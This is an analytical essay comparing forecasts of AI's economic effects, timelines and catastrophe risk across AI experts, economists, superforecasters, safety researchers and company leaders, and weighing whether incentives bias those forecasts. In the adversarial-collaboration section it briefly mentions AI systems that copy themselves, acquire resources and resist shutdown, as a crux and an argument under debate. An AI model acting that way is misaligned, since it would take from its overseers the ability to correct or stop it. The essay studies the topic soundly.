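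The groups differ more on what rapid progress would do to the economy. The economy would double in about 13 years at the AI experts' median growth rate and in about 20 at the economists'. The 95% interval around the median is 3.5% to 7.0% for the AI experts and 3.0% to 4.0% for the economists. These intervals overlap only between 3.5% and 4.0%, so the difference is probably more than noise.

Part of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts could come from disagreement about AI as well as economics. The rapid scenario only fixes what AI can do in 2030, and the growth forecast is for 2045 to 2049, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about fifteen or more years of further progress. An engineer who expects AI to keep improving quickly after 2030 and an economist who expects it to level off would give different growth rates even if they agreed completely about how economies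 absorb technology.

The historical data displayed prominently on the forecasting page may also have made the groups' forecasts more similar. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to those data. All the groups' unconditional forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 fell between 2.4% and 2.5%, close to the recent average of 2.4%. If people with very different views all start from the same number, a survey will understate how much they disagree.

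### Individuals differ more than groups

One of the study's main findings is that differences between groups are small compared with the disagreement within each group. In the scenario forecasts, the group averages for rapid progress range from 12.6% to 18.1%, but among the AI experts alone, a quarter gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more. We can therefore infer very little about someone's forecast from the fact that they work on AI.

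Karger and colleagues also break down the variation in the economic forecasts, but they divide it by scenario and by individual forecaster, without a separate part for groups. Their published figures allow a rough estimate of the missing part. Suppose a fraction p of the experts are economists. If V(E) is the variance of the economists' forecasts and V(A) the variance of the AI experts' forecasts, the variance of everyone together is

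V(all) = p·V(E) + (1 − p)·V(A) + G,

where G is the variance that comes from the two groups having different averages. For growth in 2045–2049, with no scenario assumed, the published standard deviations are 2.166 for economists, 2.286 for AI experts and 2.243 for everyone together. Squaring them gives variances of 4.69, 5.23 and 5.03. Economists are 69 of the 121 experts, so p is 0.57 and G comes to about 0.11.

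That is roughly 2% of the total. About 73% is individual forecasters' own uncertainty, since each gave a range of possible growth rates. If we leave that out, the group difference accounts for about 8% of the disagreement among experts. This figure may be a little low, because the team capped growth at 10% when it combined the forecasts, and some AI experts went well above that.

The finding holds less well when respondents assume rapid progress. The median growth forecasts of the AI experts and the economists then differ by 1.8 percentage points, more than the 1.5-point range that covers the middle half of the economists' forecasts. The AI experts' forecasts vary much more. A quarter of the experts expected growth of 3.1% or less, in line with most of the economists, and a quarter expected 10% or more. The published tables don't show whether the people who expected 10% or more work for AI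 companies, which would matter a great deal here.

A small difference between groups also doesn't mean that wishes have no effect, since everyone's forecasts could be biased by a similar amount. But the result is evidence against the idea that a person's employer largely determines their forecast.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the study. It also funds work on the risks of AI and has a stake in how people see AI, and it could have influenced which questions the team asked. It is harder to see how the funder could have created or hidden a difference between groups, since all of them answered the same questions.

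### Larger effects, and not always nicer ones

AI experts' forecasts were not uniformly rosier than economists', as we would expect if the experts were forecasting what they hoped for. Under rapid progress, the median AI expert expected unemployment of 8.0% in 2050, compared with 6.0% for the median economist. AI experts expected workers to receive 40% of the country's economic output, while economists expected 45% (the 2025 figure was about 55%). AI experts also expected a lower income for the typical household, $95,000 compared with $100,000, despite forecasting much faster economic growth.

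So AI experts expect AI to have larger effects, including harmful ones, like the Germans in the previous section who expected both more benefit and more risk from AI. This pattern fits a belief that AI is powerful better than it fits general optimism.

Someone with shares in an AI company might see these forecasts differently, though. If a smaller share of the country's income goes to workers, a larger share goes to owners of capital, including shareholders. A forecast of fast growth with a shrinking share for labour is bad news for most people but rather good news for someone with a large stake in an AI company. Whether it looks like wishful thinking depends on whether we assume the forecaster was hoping for a good society or a high share price.

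The survey also asked which policies people supported, which provides some evidence, usually missing, of what the same respondents wanted. Under one proposal, a "Manhattan Project for AI", the federal government would spend 0.4% of GDP a year (about $120 billion in 2025) to speed up AI research and infrastructure, funded by a sales tax. Among economists, 55.8% supported it, compared with 44.6% of the public, 34.6% of AI experts and 21.1% of superforecasters. More AI experts (42.3%) than economists (30.5%) supported taxing heavy users of electricity for AI.

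Economists were the group most in favour of speeding up AI, but they expected the least growth from rapid progress. AI experts expected the most growth and were much less in favour of speeding it up. If wanting faster AI led people to expect more from it, economists should have expected more growth than AI experts.

This is weak evidence about company staff, for two reasons. First, the 34.6% who supported the plan are 18 of 52 people, and some or all of them may be policy researchers, so support among the 27 industry professionals could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds. Second, a person can want AI quickly without wanting the government to pay for it. An engineer at a private company might see a federal programme as a competitor, or might dislike the tax.

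Company staff do appear separately in the analysis of people's written reasons, where a language model tagged the arguments they used. When explaining their productivity forecasts, industry professionals and superforecasters mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists or policy researchers did. It is a little surprising that people who build AI raised this doubt more often than people who study the economy. Policy researchers mentioned an AI investment bubble most often. Neither pattern suggests that industry professionals were especially enthusiastic about AI, although counting how often people mention an argument doesn't show how much weight they gave it.

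### What a larger panel finds

Karger and colleagues surveyed only 27 industry professionals, so they could have missed a moderate difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a better chance of finding one. Since June 2025, the institute has sent monthly surveys to 339 experts, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on AI policy. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing.

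Across those surveys, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, only small ones that were rarely statistically significant. The gap between the experts and the public was larger. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. On average, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave 22%. Since the professions mostly agreed, a job at an AI company can't be the main reason that experts expect more from AI than the public does.

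The two studies are not fully independent, because several of the same people designed both, including Ezra Karger and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for both. In February 2026 the LEAP panel also answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey, which allows a direct comparison. These are the medians.

| LEAP group, February 2026 | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly GDP growth in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
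|---|---|---|
| Industry and policy professionals (126) | 23% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists (51) | 15% | 5.5% |
| Economists (54) | 20% | 4.0% |
| Superforecasters (54–55) | 15% | 3.4% |
| Public (706) | 20% | 5.0% |

The computer scientists' growth forecasts are much closer to those of the industry and policy professionals than to those of the economists. This suggests that the gap in the earlier study had more to do with people's training than with their employers, although the computer scientists have stakes of their own. Economists know that electricity and computers took decades to show up in the growth figures, and many of them cited such delays when they explained their forecasts. Computer scientists probably think more about what AI could do.

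The pattern is different for the chance of rapid progress, where the industry and policy professionals' median forecast is 8 points above the computer scientists'. This is the strongest evidence in either study that people at AI companies might expect faster progress than academics who know the same technology. The medians somewhat exaggerate the gap, because people favor round numbers and a few changed answers can move a median several points. The professionals' lower and upper quartiles are 12% and 30%, compared with 10% and 25% for the computer scientists, which suggests a typical difference of perhaps 5 points. That difference is probably not due to chance, but the policy professionals may account for some of it.

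### A question about what other people will say

Groups are harder to compare on the scenario question because it asked people to predict how the panel would judge the situation in 2030. The first version of the LEAP report said instead that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. After criticism from readers, including a detailed analysis by the blogger titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now describe the figure as the share of panelists who will say that progress was rapid.

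The two readings can give very different probabilities. Suppose an expert is certain that AI will make moderate progress, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. She would answer 23%, even though her own probability of rapid progress is zero. So the 23% can't be read as the experts' own probability of rapid progress.

Comparing employers is difficult because everyone is predicting the same panel's verdict. An engineer might be convinced that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030 but give a low answer because he expects the economists on the panel to deny it. If many people think this way, the groups' answers will be closer together than their actual beliefs. Karger and colleagues' respondents were also predicting an expert panel's verdict, so their small differences on the scenarios may be understated for the same reason.

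LEAP's question about AGI also depends on the panel's judgment. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

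LEAP's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gives that an 80% chance, and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 overall. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that happens around 2057. This estimate treats the medians as if they all came from one person, which is only roughly right, but it suggests that comparing LEAP's 2050 with an unconditional date from another survey makes the panel look about seven years more hopeful, or more alarmed, than it is.

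Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047. They also gave the earliest median date, 2028, for when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Most superforecasters don't make their living from AI. If a professional stake were the main reason people expect AI soon, the experts should have given earlier dates than the superforecasters.

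In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public forecast that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The groups fell in the same order on the eight-hour tasks, with the most positive group expecting AI to succeed soonest and the least positive expecting it to take longest. Three groups are far too few to establish that people who think AI will be good also expect it sooner, and the groups differ in many other ways. But the panelists answered both questions, so the institute could check whether the link holds among individuals, as AI Impacts proposed.

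In the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half in nine months. A stake in AI can't explain why the superforecasters moved towards the experts, but reading the experts' published forecasts may have influenced them.

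All of these groups forecast much later dates than the heads of the leading AI companies, who have predicted human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. Most LEAP experts rejected dates that early.

### Who counts as industry

The word "industry" covers different people in each survey. The AI Impacts surveys select people who have published research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says the questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which makes the series useful for following the field over time. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a newer round that recruited people in the same way in 2024.

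An industry respondent in these surveys is therefore a company employee who publishes papers. That could be a scientist at OpenAI or someone who works on speech recognition for a carmaker. An engineer who trains unreleased models and publishes nothing can't be in the sample, even if she owns a lot of company stock. The academic group is mixed too, since professors advise companies, start their own and take leave to work at others. If the two groups give similar answers, it may be because many of their members have similar careers.

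Karger and colleagues invited people based on their employer, which comes closer to what we need. But they included companies that build tools on leading models as well as the companies that make the models. Of up to 2,209 invitations to industry staff, 1,755 went to people at heavily funded startups. Many of these people probably hold shares, but it isn't obvious which forecast those shares would encourage. If a startup sells legal software built on another company's model, a general AI that can do legal work unaided could put it out of business, so its staff might hope for steady progress but fear AGI.

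LEAP's industry group is the best documented. Of the 76 industry experts who had completed the first three surveys, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other leading AI companies or had contributed to top models. The remaining 35 came from literature searches, referrals and other sources. The experts are unusually distinguished scientists, with a median of 9,100 citations, so they are not typical of the staff even at their own companies.

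A bias among the 20 people at the five companies would be hard to detect in the average for all 76 people in industry. Suppose working at one of these companies raises a person's answer on rapid progress by ten percentage points, which is a large bias given that the typical answer is about 20%, and the other 56 people's answers are unaffected. The industry average then rises by 20/76 of ten points, or 2.6 points. If we compare the 76 with LEAP's 51 computer scientists, and assume answers vary as much as they did in February 2026, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. A survey of that size would find a statistically significant difference less than one time in four.

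Even the 20 don't all have the same kind of stake. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and their share prices depend on much besides the arrival of AGI. For staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly all the value of their shares depends on how AI develops. Testing whether equity affects forecasts would require a good number of people from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and data on how much equity each person holds. The category "industry" doesn't show where people work or how much equity they have.

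Those people are also the hardest to recruit. Only 30 industry professionals completed Karger and colleagues' survey, or about 1.4% of those invited (slightly more if some names were on both of the team's lists). Eight hours of work at $100 an hour is decent pay for a junior researcher, but it gives an engineer with several million dollars in shares little financial reason to take part. Karger and colleagues say their sample may not capture the people in the industry with the most extreme beliefs about AI's capabilities. If those people often hold the most valuable shares, the survey has left out much of the group in which a link between money and forecasts would be easiest to find.

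## Why do AI safety researchers give higher odds of catastrophe?

AI safety researchers dread a catastrophe more than most people do, yet they give it some of the highest odds. In Field's survey, they were the group least likely to say the risks were overstated. Wishful thinking would have led them to give lower odds. Critics suspect that money and status push their forecasts up, but safety researchers tend to answer that they were already worried before they took the job.

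The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought worried and unworried forecasters together to argue about the risk. Its results make some explanations of the gap less likely, though it didn't set out to test anyone's motives.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some experts specialised in AI and others in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general (the risk of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future). The participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages.

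Forecasters in 2022 could not be paid for the accuracy of their predictions about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already named slow feedback as a reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions. For long-run questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. It also gave prizes for good written explanations. Participants could thus earn money by understanding the other side and persuading it.

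The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and the nuclear figures come from a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters | Ratio |
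|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the two sides disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. But the ratio between their forecasts was almost as large for nuclear extinction as for AI, and nuclear specialists don't depend on AI safety grants. Participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear threats. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from something broader than AI. It could be a gloomier view of the world, or an effect of spending a career on any danger, including the temptation to make that danger sound important.

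The tournament's AI experts included published AI researchers from companies and universities as well as generalists at think tanks, so not all of them were safety researchers. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major threat. Experts also dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters (51%, against 19%). If the less worried experts were the ones who left, the medians overstate how worried experts are, but nobody has shown that this happened.

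Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of the eightfold gap. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 74.8% and the AI experts' was 87%. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its arrival forecast gives a rough chance of extinction if AGI arrives. This is about 0.5% for superforecasters and 3.4% for AI experts, still almost a sevenfold difference. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but even an arrival forecast of 100% from the experts would not have closed the gap.

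Small probabilities are also hard to measure. When the institute asked members of the public for extinction risks as odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the two groups' estimates differ by less than a factor of ten, so even a weak effect would matter if it influenced one group more than the other.

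### Four months of discussion

Months of shared discussion didn't bring the two groups into agreement, and hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants. Superforecasters came to agree more with each other. The standard deviation of their estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the rise.

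Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also found that these believers overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

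The pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it would also appear if the believers had a consistent theory that AI becomes deadly only once it far exceeds human ability. People who held that theory would have no reason to make unusual predictions about the next two years. Superforecasters' predictions about 2100 were just as impossible to check, so they too could have kept a view because it was comfortable.

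Misjudging other people's forecasts is also weak evidence of bias. The institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of risk, but people in the majority can predict well just by assuming that others agree with them. Suppose that 80 people in a group of 100 think the risk is 1%, the other 20 think it is 20%, and everyone assumes others think as they do. The 80 will predict the group's median perfectly and the 20 will guess far too high, even though nobody has more insight than anyone else.

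Several participants blamed the format. One said they had never seen a comment thread change minds the way conversation could, another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The institute designed its next project partly to deal with complaints like these.

### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded this project, suggested the initial candidates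 for the concerned group.

The team paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic put in 80 hours over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant put in 31. The sceptics did extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Everyone debated on a private forum, and every two weeks pairs of opponents held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

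The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
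|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap is very large because the team chose participants who disagreed, so it doesn't measure how far safety researchers are from everyone else. The study can measure how participants' forecasts changed. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a milder kind of AI takeover, and one gave no reason. The sceptics' arguments may have moved two or three of the eleven concerned participants.

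Misunderstanding isn't a good explanation for the gap. At the end, each side listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. Sceptics could explain the argument that an AI with almost any goal might seek resources and resist shutdown, and concerned participants could explain the arguments that killing everyone is hard and that long theoretical arguments have a poor record. However, three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood.

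### What they disagreed about

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted demonstrations instead of theory, so a yes would worry them, while a no would reassure the concerned because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

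Sceptics who update consistently can't think they are likely to raise their forecasts much, because the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by probability, must equal their present one. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A sceptic who expects to remain a sceptic is not necessarily being stubborn.

Both groups thought it likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy the most powerful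 systems.

The groups' forecasts are much closer over a longer period. The team asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. These figures are medians, so they needn't add up to 100%.

| When AI first causes one of the bad outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
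| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

So the sceptics were also worried about AI, but they thought it would very likely take longer to go wrong and that people would probably survive if it did.

The two groups' underlying disagreement was about how to reason. One concerned participant observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose that each list has five items and each item has a 50% chance. The first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second about 97%. Both calculations are correct, and nearly all the disagreement is about which outcome to treat as the default. Sceptics start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants start from the extinction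 of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

### What a surviving gap implies

The lack of agreement seems odd in light of a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people can't disagree if they start with identical prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities. If people still disagree, they started with different prior beliefs, they don't fully know or trust each other's judgments, or someone isn't reasoning well.

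Different starting points are enough by themselves. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio measures how much better a piece of evidence fits catastrophe than safety. The concerned group's initial 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and the sceptics' 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999, which makes the concerned group's odds 333 times higher. If everyone reads each new fact in the same way, both groups multiply their odds by the same number and the factor of 333 never changes. Their percentages will eventually meet, but only once the evidence is overwhelming. By the end of the project the factor was about 208, and some of that fall came from the news.

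The result is evidence against the idea that safety researchers gave high odds because they knew arguments that others hadn't heard, since explaining those arguments barely raised the sceptics' forecasts. But it doesn't rule out an advantage from knowledge that people can't or won't share. One concerned participant, discussing how present methods might lead to superintelligence, declined to go into more detail in a "relatively public setting". Eight weeks may also be too short to pass on a feel for the technology that took years to acquire.

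People with no money at stake in AI can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations in various fields. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars' reputations are tied to their theories, so a personal stake may explain their stubbornness as well, but the problem isn't unique to AI safety.

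The gap can't tell us which side is wrong. Short-run accuracy doesn't help either, because it had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### Surveys of safety staff

Few people have surveyed safety organisations directly. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He published the 44 replies as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The respondents came from MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, university research centres and elsewhere. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

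That is ten times the tournament experts' 3%, but the two questions are very different. A future in which nobody dies but humanity loses most of its potential because of AI would count under Bensinger's question but not under the tournament's. Also, 73 of the 117 people surveyed didn't answer, so the median for the whole group could in principle be almost anywhere.

Bensinger himself also noted that some respondents had followed an online discussion of the questions, which could have anchored their answers. He added that they knew he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high. One commenter found the results surprisingly high compared with other estimates and doubted that these influences were strong enough to explain the difference.

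An August 2020 survey of prominent safety and governance researchers had a higher response rate, 56% (75 of 135 people). But its main purpose was to find out which routes to catastrophe they thought most likely, so it is less useful for comparing their overall worry with other people's.

People outside AI safety also give high forecasts. Field notes that roughly 40% of the machine learning researchers in an AI Impacts survey gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Most people who publish at machine learning conferences earn nothing from AI being dangerous. Their answers show that people can give high forecasts without being paid to work on safety, though a safety salary could still push a forecast higher.

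### The charge about money and status

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the best-known version of the charge in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them would bring AGI closer. Such a claim can attract money even though outsiders have no way to check it. Taylor presented this as her opinion, supported by suggestive evidence rather than proof.

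Her argument was about forecasts of early dates, but it also applies to forecasts of risk, since a safety group would struggle to raise money if the technology were coming soon but harmless.

In a 2023 essay, the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he was sceptical of very high estimates of AI risk, such as 80% by 2070. He worried that people are more likely to discover and spread some arguments than others, that the community discussing AI risk has poor reasoning habits, and that arguments for high risk rely on long chains of inference built on vague concepts. He still thought the risk was important.

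Sempere's point about arguments could hold even if everyone were honest and unbiased. Suppose a hundred people are paid to work out how AI could go wrong, and two are paid to look for flaws in their work. A fair-minded newcomer will meet many more good arguments for danger than against it, and will forecast a higher risk than they would after a balanced search. Funding would then have raised the forecast without influencing how any individual weighed the evidence. The adversarial collaboration is mild evidence against a strong version of this, because the sceptics read the arguments that Open Philanthropy's staff thought best and still ended at 0.12%. But they had already heard and rejected some of the case for danger, so they may be unusually hard to persuade.

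A direct test would need to match individual forecasts with individual grants or salaries, and nobody appears to have published such data. The closest thing is the list of people whom Open Philanthropy's staff recommended for the collaboration. But the institute had asked for people with high forecasts, so the list can't show whether the funder rewards such forecasts.

Several sceptics in the collaboration thought a risk of about 1% was already alarming, and one argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If 1% is enough to justify a large research programme, safety researchers don't need to claim 20% to stay employed. This weakens the charge that incentives inflate their forecasts, but doesn't refute it. Funders compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so a higher estimate helps AI safety win funding. Researchers' status among colleagues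 may also depend on sounding equally worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues published the forecasts under aliases, so participants couldn't use their numbers to impress the public or a future donor. The concerned group's median was still 20%, which makes it less likely that its members were only giving numbers they didn't believe to influence an audience. But aliases can't remove a bias from forecasts that people sincerely believe, and the funder's staff had suggested some of the participants.

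Defenders of safety researchers also argue that outsiders have incentives to sound moderate. A professor who announces a 30% chance of human extinction risks looking like a crank. Superforecasters built their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within two years, where predicting dramatic change is usually a mistake, and they may be just as reluctant to predict it by 2100. This argument is plausible, but like the charge it answers, it shows only a motive for bias, not that the forecasts are biased.

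Social ties probably matter on both sides. Among the cruxes in the collaboration, the sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. The concerned group's second most informative question was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, but the median sceptic thought the answer would tell them nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were treating trusted peers as a source of evidence, not copying them to fit in. The blogger Scott Alexander reacted similarly in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He had put AI extinction at 33%, and found it awkward that both of the tournament's groups were so far from him and the people he trusted.

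### Fear, funding and belief before the job

The dispute conflates three claims: that fear inflates safety researchers' forecasts, that funding inflates them, and that the researchers believed in the danger before they took the job. Each could be true or false regardless of the others.

The concerned group didn't give higher odds to every frightening outcome, as it should have if fear raised people's forecasts in general. For a large fall in human well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI, its median was 2% and the sceptics' was 4%. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so the concerned group's higher odds of extinction left less probability for everything else. But its three extinction medians add up to only 15.5%, too little to explain a factor of two. The concerned group also gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with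 the sceptics' 2%, and no concerned participant gave a lower figure than any sceptic. Growth like that isn't obviously something to fear (six of the eleven thought it would make catastrophe less likely). The concerned group seems to expect AI to be extremely powerful, whether its effects are good or bad, more than it expects bad outcomes in general. A fear specifically of uncontrolled AI could still have raised its forecasts, since the groups differed most on extinction.

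Funding could more easily explain the whole pattern, because forecasts of explosive growth and of extinction both make AI look like the most important subject in the world. But it doesn't explain why three concerned participants lowered their forecasts because politicians were starting to take AI risk seriously in the spring of 2023. That attention was good for the field's prospects, and people would lower their forecasts in response if they thought the danger depended on what governments do. This is weak evidence against the funding explanation, though, because three people are very few and nobody would lose a grant over a fall from 25% to 20%.

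The claim that safety researchers believed AI was dangerous before they joined the field is the most plausible of the three, but it has the least data supporting it. Twenty years ago, AI safety made little sense as a career unless a person already thought the danger was real. It pays better now, and some recent recruits may have come for the work and become worried through their colleagues. No published survey of safety staff seems to have recorded what people believed before they were hired.

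Even if safety researchers believed in the risk before they joined the field, their forecasts could still be biased. Someone who put the odds of catastrophe at 10% when they joined could drift to 30% after years among people who share the worry, rarely hearing a good objection. But a person who joined for the salary might learn enough on the job to have sound reasons for 30%. Dread could also lower a forecast. If wishful thinking affects safety researchers as it is supposed to affect everyone else, their published odds are lower than the ones they would give if they didn't care about the outcome.

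## Do the forecasts of company leaders and investors follow their money?

AI company leaders have far more money at stake than most of the engineers and academics in the surveys, and they predict some of the earliest dates. Investors have a similar interest but seldom publish forecasts, so economists try to infer their expectations from the prices they pay.

### Early dates and large stakes

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares the years by which five groups forecast a 25% chance of AGI. The last column of this table is inferred from each group's position.

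| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Definition of AGI | Likely stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear | Shares, funding, recruitment |
| Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, January 2025 | 2027 | Four-part test that includes robotics | Mostly a reputation for accuracy |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, 2023 | About 2029 | Same as Metaculus | A reputation for accuracy |
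| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | AI does all tasks better than humans | Success of their field |
| Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament, 2022 | 2047 | Same as Metaculus | A reputation for accuracy |

Company leaders have the most money at stake and give the earliest date, but the groups' forecasts are hard to compare. They come from different years and use different definitions, and the superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT. Only the leaders and the Metaculus users made their forecasts in the same month, and their dates are one year apart. Few Metaculus users can have held shares worth as much as a founder's, so people can expect AGI very soon without having billions at stake. However, 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus users are unusually keen on AI, since they choose to forecast it in their spare time. By February 2026, the date by which they gave AGI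 a 25% chance of arriving had slipped to 2029.

The leaders' figure of a 25% chance of AGI by 2026 is also rough. 80,000 Hours summarises them as saying that AGI was two to five years away, and it seems to have derived the probability itself from their looser statements. It suspects the leaders of hyping their work to raise money, but gives their views some weight because they see new systems first.

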